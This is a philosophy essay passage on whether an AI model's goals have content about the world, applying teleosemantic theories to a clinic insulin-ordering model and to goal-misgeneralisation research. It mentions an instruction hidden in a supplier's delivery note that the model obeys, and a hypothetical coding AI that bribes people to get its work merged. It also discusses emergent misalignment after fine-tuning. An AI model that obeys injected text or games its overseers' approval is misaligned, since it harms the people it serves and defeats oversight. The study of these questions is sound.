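But this works only if the mechanism's function is to fit the sentence's meaning and not just its string of letters. The way people trained the model suggests that it is. They wrote the instructions in a language they understood, cared about the letters only because of what the words meant, and marked a translation down if it said something different from the original.

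Suppose the manager leaves a letter out of "insulin" and asks for "inulin", a plant fibre sold as a food supplement. The model then has a goal about fibre if the mechanism's function is to fit the words, and a goal about insulin if its function is to fit what the writer wants. Either way, the goal is about a substance rather than a line of text. Feedback training probably favours the second function, since people like a model that notices such slips. In that case, the manager's wish gives the goal its content, and the word is evidence of that wish.

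The account also allows that a model can misunderstand an instruction. Suppose the model loses track of a long prompt and builds a state that leads it to order insulin syringes. Because the mechanism worked in roughly its usual way, the state still has the derived function of keeping insulin in stock, but fails to perform it. This standard is vague because Millikan leaves open how closely the process has to resemble past successes.

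Her looser standard may even cover goals that an outsider plants. Drugs such as nicotine trigger dopamine release directly, so the brain strengthens the connections behind drug-seeking behaviour without the usual kind of reward. Garson and Papineau deny that the strengthened connections have derived functions. Roloff replies that they do, because the strengthening itself works normally and only its trigger is abnormal. Similarly, a supplier might hide the line "order only our most expensive brand" in a delivery note, and the model might obey it. The mechanism would be working normally on a text that it shouldn't have treated as an instruction. By Roloff's reasoning, the resulting goal would have a content, and the supplier would have chosen it.

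It is less certain that the mechanism's function extends to physical outcomes. A model whose raters only read its orders has no history of keeping insulin in stock, but the present account does not require one, because successes with other instructions also count. When someone asked for a translation and got a correct one, the mechanism brought about what the instruction called for. But in such cases people were asking for text. This history fits a function of bringing about whatever instructions call for, but it also fits a function of producing whatever text would be appropriate. If the function is the second one, the clinic model's goal state is supposed to produce a suitable order, and once it does, it has performed its function even if the delivery van breaks down.

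### Meaning from an existing practice

The order itself could be about insulin in either case. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if nothing inside the model has mental content. Grindrod thinks philosophers have relied too much on theories of how mental states get their content, when the question about outputs concerns language. A model, like a human speaker, can rely on a practice that other people have established.

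Grindrod first applies Evans's later theory of names, from 1982. On this theory, every name has a naming practice and a body of information, some of it possibly false, that people associate with the thing named. Producers can add information because they can recognise the thing and deal with it directly, while consumers only draw on the information already there. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but still refers to Aristotle when using it. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too, because they have stored the relevant information and can use it flexibly. Researchers have found, for example, that models with only pretraining do fairly well at sorting names in a text into people, places and organisations.

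If we extend the theory from names to "insulin", the nurses and pharmacists who handle the vials are producers, and the clinic model is a consumer. The sceptic is then partly right, because although the model can use the word to refer to insulin, people have to maintain the word's connection with insulin.

Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, and Grindrod drops this requirement. Cappelen and Dever recommend this kind of revision more generally. They propose removing features that only humans have from theories of content, then applying what remains to AI systems. This seems reasonable, because philosophers developed the theories with human speakers in mind and may have included features that reference doesn't need. But reference may still need a feature that looks specific to humans. For example, Evans used the intention to explain which practice a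 speaker is taking part in when two things share a name.

Grindrod suggests an alternative, citing Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how a conversation continues, can help determine what a word referred to. This proposal is harder to accept for goals than for statements. Suppose the clinic has two suppliers called Hansen and the manager tells the model to order from Hansen. If her reply tomorrow determines which one the instruction was about, then tonight the model is pursuing a goal whose content is not yet settled.

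Millikan's theory of language requires even less of the speaker. Words and grammatical forms survive because both speakers and hearers benefit when hearers respond to them in certain ways. The function of statements is to produce true beliefs in hearers, and the function of commands is to produce compliance, though particular ones may fail. A sentence's meaning depends on this history of use, not on what the speaker has in mind. An ant's trail that happens to spell a sentence has no such history. Grindrod thinks a language model's sentences do have one, because training made the model sensitive to the conditions in which people use each word. He concedes that this history doesn't explain the model's words in the same way that it explains human speech.

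This is a good account of the prompt and the order. The function of the manager's sentence is to get its reader to keep insulin in stock, and the function of the model's order is to get the wholesaler to send vials. But a sentence can have such a function even if its producer has no goal. A shelf could release a printed card that reads "send forty vials of insulin" whenever its last box is removed. The card would be an order for insulin, even though the shelf has no goals. Grindrod claims only that outputs are meaningful, so his argument doesn't show that the model has a goal about insulin.

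Grindrod doubts that pretraining gives a model's states content about the world, agreeing with a 2021 argument by Patrick Butlin, who has since modified his position. Even then, Butlin's objection was that the models' task was to predict words, not that they lacked senses. He thought a chatbot built for medical triage could represent a patient's rash, because it would have to keep track of the rash to do its job, and could share people's concept of a rash by deferring to how they use the word. If a model can acquire a task through an instruction, as the derived-function account implies, the same reasoning might apply to the clinic model.

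### The courier and the clerk

The remaining objection is that an instruction's meaning might pass through a model without becoming the content of any of the model's goals. Suppose a courier carries a sealed order for insulin. The order is about insulin, but the courier's goal is to get the envelope to the right address. She would do the same things if the order were for bandages.

Suppose the manager sends a new clerk to the pharmacy for insulin. The clerk has never heard the word and assumes that insulin is a kind of bandage, but he still wants to bring back insulin. He asks the pharmacist for it, accepts a cold vial instead of the bandages he expected, and gives it back if she says it contains only saline. In 1979 Tyler Burge made the point about deference for beliefs, using the example of a man who tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The man is wrong,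 because arthritis affects only joints, but his belief is still about arthritis. Likewise, the clerk's desire can be about insulin even though he understands the word only by deferring to others.

The clerk differs from the courier because what the order says affects what he does and when he considers the job finished. He need not know more about insulin than the courier, who might be a diabetic who injects it every day. We can test the clinic model for this difference. If the manager's instruction mentions bandages instead, the model should check a different line of the stock list and stop taking the refrigerator into account. If a pharmacist writes that the vials in the last delivery contain saline, it should order again, even though their labels say "insulin" and the list shows a full shelf. A model that passes these tests is more like the clerk than the courier.

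However, a translation program would pass a simple version of the first test without having a goal about insulin. When it turns the manager's instruction into French, it treats "insulin" differently from "bandages", and it may also accept corrections about which French word to use. Millikan's account can explain why it still has no such goal. The translation mechanism's function is complete once it has produced a correct French sentence, so its internal states inherit no further function involving insulin. For the clinic model's goal to be about insulin, the instruction-following mechanism must have a function that goes beyond producing words. The second test is therefore better evidence, since only the clinic model has to start again if the vials turn out to contain saline.

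A sceptic could reply that the model can start again only by writing another message, whereas the clerk can hand back the vial. But a manager who runs the clinic by email from abroad also only writes messages, and her goal is still about insulin. Her past experience of handling vials can't explain this, because the clerk's goal was about insulin before he had handled any. The more serious difference is that the clerk and the manager already wanted things other than messages, and neither acquired those wants by being rewarded for writing good messages. The comparison with the clerk therefore supports a goal about insulin only if training gave the model's mechanism a function that extends beyond text to things like insulin.

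The same model can also be a courier in one arrangement and a clerk in another. Suppose the clinic buys a separate ordering program and asks the model only to forward the manager's messages to it. The model then passes on "Keep the clinic stocked with insulin" unchanged, and the instruction it carries out is the one to forward messages. If the ordering program breaks down and the shelf empties, the model has still achieved its goal.

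## Choosing between contents that fit the same training

In the trained version of the clinic case, no instruction mentions insulin, so the goal's content has to come from the history of training. That history may fit several contents equally well. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of content, and their standard example is a frog.

A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving that it sees. In its pond, most such things are flies, which are food. Suppose the frog snaps at a lead pellet that someone flicks past it. The visual state that causes the snap is mistaken if it means *fly* or *food*, but if it means *something small, dark and moving*, the state is accurate and the frog is just unlucky. The state might also be about the pattern that light from the fly makes on the retina, rather than anything in the pond, because that pattern triggers the state.

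The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's detector represents flies or small, dark, moving things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his objection, if the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. We can therefore describe the detector's function either way, and if its content depends on which description we choose, the frog does not have that content independently of us.

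The usual reply is that a trait is for the effects that caused it to be selected, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for thumping. This rules out side effects, but it doesn't decide between the candidate contents of the frog's detector. The frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so their look and their nutritional value both helped to preserve the detector. Neander illustrates the problem with a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin. The change increases the antelope's oxygen uptake, which lets it graze on higher ground and so improves its diet and chances of survival, and each of these effects helped to spread the gene.

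### What the frog sees

Millikan starts from the state's consumer, here the system that catches prey. She asks what had to be true when that system did its job in the past and so helped to preserve systems of its kind. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state means *frog food*. Critics object that the fly also had to be free of disease and that no crow could be standing nearby, yet nobody wants to include the absence of crows in the content. Millikan can answer a similar worry about gravity and oxygen by saying that only conditions that normally vary with the state belong to its content.

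Neander starts from the state's producer, the frog's visual system, and asks what selection favoured it for responding to. It can't respond to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On her view the state means *something small, dark and moving*. It is about the object rather than the retinal pattern, because the frog responds to the object by means of the pattern and not the other way round. The state can still be wrong, as when a frog with brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand.

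Dretske illustrated the problem of distance with sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them toward magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen mud they need. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, but not if they only indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske saw no way to choose between these descriptions while the bacteria had only one way of detecting low oxygen. In 1986 he therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, since its content could then not be equated with any fixed list of nearby signals. By that standard, a frog with one fixed way of detecting flies has no determinate content about them. Loewer objected that the list still becomes fixed at death, when learning stops. Dretske later dropped the requirement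 as a condition for having content.

Shea suggests adding a requirement about information to the appeal to functions. This alone doesn't settle what the frog's state represents, because the state carries information about both food and dark specks. Agar combines the candidates and says the state represents small, dark, moving food.

Pietroski's story of the kimu makes the disagreement between Millikan and Neander easier to judge. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, and on Neander's it means *red*. But if someone plants a red flag among the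 snorf, the kimu will walk towards it. Avoiding the snorf explains why kimu have the state, but we can better predict where a kimu will go by saying that it likes red. People who ask about an AI system's goals usually want to predict what it will do.

### The rules applied to the clinic model

Suppose the developers trained the clinic model for a year at a real clinic. When it ordered well, vials arrived, a nurse counted them and updated the list, and the manager read the list and marked the month as good. Her mark was the reward. The list was never wrong, so insulin, records and approval always came together:

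order → vials → list → approval → change in the weights.

The candidate contents of the frog's state lie along the chain of causes leading to it, while those of a goal lie along the chain of effects leading from it, since directive content concerns what a state is supposed to bring about. Fodor's objection applies to both. If the patients' health improved but the manager never looked at it, their health had no influence on the weights and is ruled out, like the thumping of the heart. The vials, the list and the approval all remain candidates because each was a step toward the reward.

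Millikan's rule, applied as she applies it to the frog, favours approval, because vials that the manager never heard about would have earned nothing, while a good mark given by mistake would have earned the full reward. But approval is to this model roughly what survival and reproduction are to an animal, because every state that training kept had to contribute to it. Papineau holds that a desire has a more specific function, which he identifies by asking what would be at fault in a failure. If blood circulates but carries no oxygen, the lungs may be at fault, so the heart's own function is only to pump. By this reasoning the goal is not about approval, since the goal state contributed stock, or a figure for stock, and would not be at fault if a bad-tempered manager withheld approval. Applied strictly, though, the test rules out too much. The goal state is not at fault when a delivery van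 breaks down either, so only the order would be left as its content. Thirst is still for water, even though it is not at fault when a paralysed arm prevents someone from drinking.

Neander's rule is meant for perception, so it applies directly only to the model's low-stock state. The frog cannot react to nutrition, but the model does react to a shortage of insulin, by reacting to what a nurse writes about it. Selection favoured the response to the nurse's words as a means of responding to the shortage, so the state is about insulin rather than the words. If the developers had made up the stock lists, there would have been no shortages to respond to, and the state would be about the list. If we extend the same reasoning to the goal, it gives no useful place to stop, because every step in the chain is a means to the next, and the last is the reward.

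Dretske's early rule favours insulin as the content if the model can learn new signs of how much insulin is left. The model already uses lists, messages and delivery notes. It can also use a red sticker on the refrigerator door if the manager explains that the sticker means the shelf is empty. This works even with frozen weights, as long as the explanation stays in the prompt. Shea's requirement also helps a little. If a state carries information only about its causes, the low-stock state cannot carry information about that month's mark, which came later, so only insulin and the list remain as candidates.

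Given this history, none of the rules excludes insulin on the grounds that the model only reads and writes. Insulin is one of several candidate contents because other things lay on the same path to reward. The desires of an animal with eyes and limbs also have several candidate contents, for the same reason.

### Failing at one goal or succeeding at another

Machine-learning researchers ran into a similar difficulty in games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels with a coin at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but went to the end of the level instead of the coin. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent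 that needed keys to open boxes and was trained where boxes outnumbered keys. When keys outnumbered boxes, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. In the first experiment, "the coin" and "the end of the level" always described the same target during training, like the fly and the dark speck. In the second, the key leads to the open box, so the pair is more like the vials and the list.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any system that learns. Two settings of a network's weights can score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards, and the network's built-in tendencies and chance determine which one training produces. As a language-model example, they gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 after asking the user for the two unknown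 values. When they asked for 6 + 2, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before the answer, although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

Shah and colleagues describe Gopher as having the goal of asking the user at least one question. One could equally say that it had the goal in the prompt and pursued it badly. The frog that snaps at a pellet can likewise be described as failing by one standard or succeeding by another. On Millikan's approach, the game-playing agent's goal is arguably the coin, since only coins earned reward, and the agent fails to reach it. On an approach like Neander's, the goal is the end of the level if the agent never reacted to the coin itself. Shah and colleagues avoid the question by defining a goal as any task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as performing well, whether or not anything inside the system represents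 that goal.

They also imagine an AI system that writes software and earns reward when programmers accept its work by clicking a "merge" button. It writes useful code while that is the best way to get clicks, and bribes people once it can. This hypothetical example shows the difference between insulin and approval on a larger scale.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objected that no such example can show conclusively which goal, if any, a system has learned, because researchers could observe only its behaviour, not its inner workings. That was a fair criticism of the early experiments, but researchers now have more evidence.

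### Cases, interventions and records

The simplest evidence comes from situations where the candidates call for different actions. The table gives three such situations for the clinic model, assuming it learns of each from a message.

| Situation | Goal about insulin | Goal about records | Goal about approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelf is full, but the list shows no vials | No order needed | Get the figure raised | Do what a manager who reads only the list would like |
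| The shelf is empty, the list shows this, and nobody will review the month | Order | Order, or edit the list | Nothing needed |
| The shelf is empty, the list shows this, and the manager has forbidden orders | Look for vials elsewhere | Edit the list | Wait |

A single answer can mislead because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system may fail a test for lack of ability rather than lack of the goal, and a system with an unwanted goal may behave well whenever doing so serves that goal. Cases where two actions serve a goal equally well can be informative. In one of their grids, two routes to the goal square were equally short, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would be expected to do so about half the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a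 key (71.4% of the time against 75.5%).

Interventions can show what a state does when its surroundings change. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a 64-layer coding model as it carried out a list of small programming tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found the next task in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current position. Three tokens before the code for a task began, these outputs yielded a correct description of the task at least 90% of the time. When the researchers copied the outputs into a program in another programming language, the model carried out the same task there in up to 96% of cases. These figures are somewhat high because a second language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches.

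This helps with the question of distance, because the string of code changed while the task stayed the same, so the state cannot be about a particular string. A similar test for the clinic example would be to copy the trained goal state into a session at a clinic that keeps no stock list, only a nurse's daily notes. If the model then ordered insulin, the state would not be tied to the list.

But this result comes from prompted goals, and the mechanism may differ for trained ones. Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence that the model keeps rereading the task description rather than carrying a goal forward from token to token. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read there, the model switched to a different task about 94% of the time. A model with a trained-in goal has no such description to reread. The closest case they studied was a model fine-tuned to give risky financial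 advice. Just before the fine-tuned model replied to a user's complaint about a husband, their method gave a description of drastic action, while the original model was heading for milder advice. These are a few examples, not a measured result. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) classes such effects, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general, with goal misgeneralisation.

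Applying teleosemantics also requires knowing what happened in training. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue addressed to interpretability researchers, gives the example of a state that is active for horses and sometimes for cows at night. Correlation alone can't show that the cows are errors, so the dialogue suggests asking what training optimised the state for. A commenter prefers to ask what the system predicts next. If it predicts that a horse will be visible when someone turns on a light, and the light shows a cow, it was wrong. For the clinic model, one could let a typing error trigger the low-stock state and see whether the model predicts that nurses will write that they have run out. We would still have to determine what the prediction is about, but the test doesn't require knowing the model's history.

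Some of the history may be recoverable even without records. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could identify what a model's fine-tuning was for when given the differences between the model's activations before and after it. At the clinic, this might reveal that someone had trained the model to order insulin, but probably not whether the manager ever opened the refrigerator, which is why the records matter. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early chatbot that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, as a possible case of a model that learned to be informative when it should have learned to be helpful and harmless. But its developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded such answers. If they did, the model did not misgeneralise.

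### A model with a known history

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose relevant training they controlled and whose candidate objectives lead to different responses to every training question. They labelled each of 375 multiple-choice questions "Distribution: A" in one copy and "Distribution: B" in another, then wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. After training on the resulting 1,500 transcripts, Gemma 3 1B, a small model, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

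In a second stage, they rewarded the model for correct answers to questions with label A, but not for using either name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. When they rewarded correct answers under label B instead, the model became Bob. The same pattern appeared when the characters differed in the language they reasoned in, English or Chinese, instead of their names.

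A model this simple may have only habits, but we can still ask whether the second stage selected for correct answers or for correct answers under label A. On Millikan's approach, it selected for correct answers. The label never varied during that stage, so it is a background condition, like gravity and oxygen in the frog's case, and the refusals under label B are failures. On Neander's approach, the objective includes the label, because training strengthened a mechanism that the first stage had taught to respond to it. The refusals are then not failures. A philosopher who counts only recent selection would find this harder to defend, since a model that ignored the label would have done just as well in the second stage. Dretske's requirement of several routes would count against any content beyond the label, because the model can tell the two sets apart only by the label. Shea's requirement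 doesn't separate the candidates if the model's states carry information about both the label and the answer. Neander's description gives the better prediction here, as it does for the kimu.

Barzdukas and colleagues warn that their labels are artificial and that natural failures may look different. Their mathematical model is more general. It treats a system as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy *i* has probability *w*ᵢ and expected reward *r*ᵢ. Each probability depends on an adjustable score *η*ᵢ through *w*ᵢ = e^*η*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*η*ⱼ. If *R* is the average reward, Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, then following the gradient changes each score at the rate

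d*η*ᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*).

Suppose that at the start of training the clinic model pursues insulin with probability 0.3, pursues a good list with probability 0.2, and neglects its work with probability 0.5. The first two policies earn 1 and neglect earns 0, so *R* is 0.5. The scores then change at rates of 0.15 for insulin, 0.10 for the list and −0.25 for neglect. Insulin's score rises faster than the list's even though both policies earn the same reward. The slope was zero in the earlier case, where raters were never mistaken, because there was no worse policy to displace.

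This result is awkward for teleosemantics. Insulin gains on the list only because it started out more likely, and the list would gain if it had started out more likely instead. So a model might end up reliably pursuing insulin although its reward never favoured insulin over the list, and a rule based on what training rewarded would not distinguish the two. The starting probabilities come from earlier training, and pretraining may well favour insulin here, since the people who order it in human writing generally want it for patients.

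### Whether indeterminacy does any harm

Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that the frog's state has no single correct content. Daniel Dennett thinks this is no problem, and Papineau accepts it for creatures that lack distinct beliefs and desires. Human desires can be indeterminate too. A woman who goes out for coffee every morning may never have settled whether she wants the taste, the caffeine or a break from work. If her desire can still be about coffee, a model's goal can still be about insulin even if its history leaves some options open. A sceptic can't use indeterminacy to show that the goal is about text either, because a history that fits both contents favours neither.

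How much harm indeterminacy does depends on whether one candidate can be present without the other, and on what happens when it is. Nothing can be triangular without having three sides, so it makes no practical difference which of the two someone is looking for. But whenever the refrigerator fails, the insulin and the list no longer match. The coffee drinker can think about what she wants and tell a friend. The clinic model can also answer if the manager asks, but its answer is weak evidence, because raters would have approved of "insulin" whichever goal it had.

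The model's weights and the text it reads largely determine what it will do when the refrigerator fails, even if the content of its goal is indeterminate. The clinic can find out in advance by staging a failure. Developers can also include such failures in training, provided that the reward depends on what is on the shelf. Shah and colleagues saw the effect of a similar change in training in a game where agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered periods without monsters and switched to collecting apples. But developers have to think of the difference first, and they cannot produce some differences in time. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose behaviour depended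 on the year in the task. Training it on tasks from 2025 left it performing poorly on tasks from 2026, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks.
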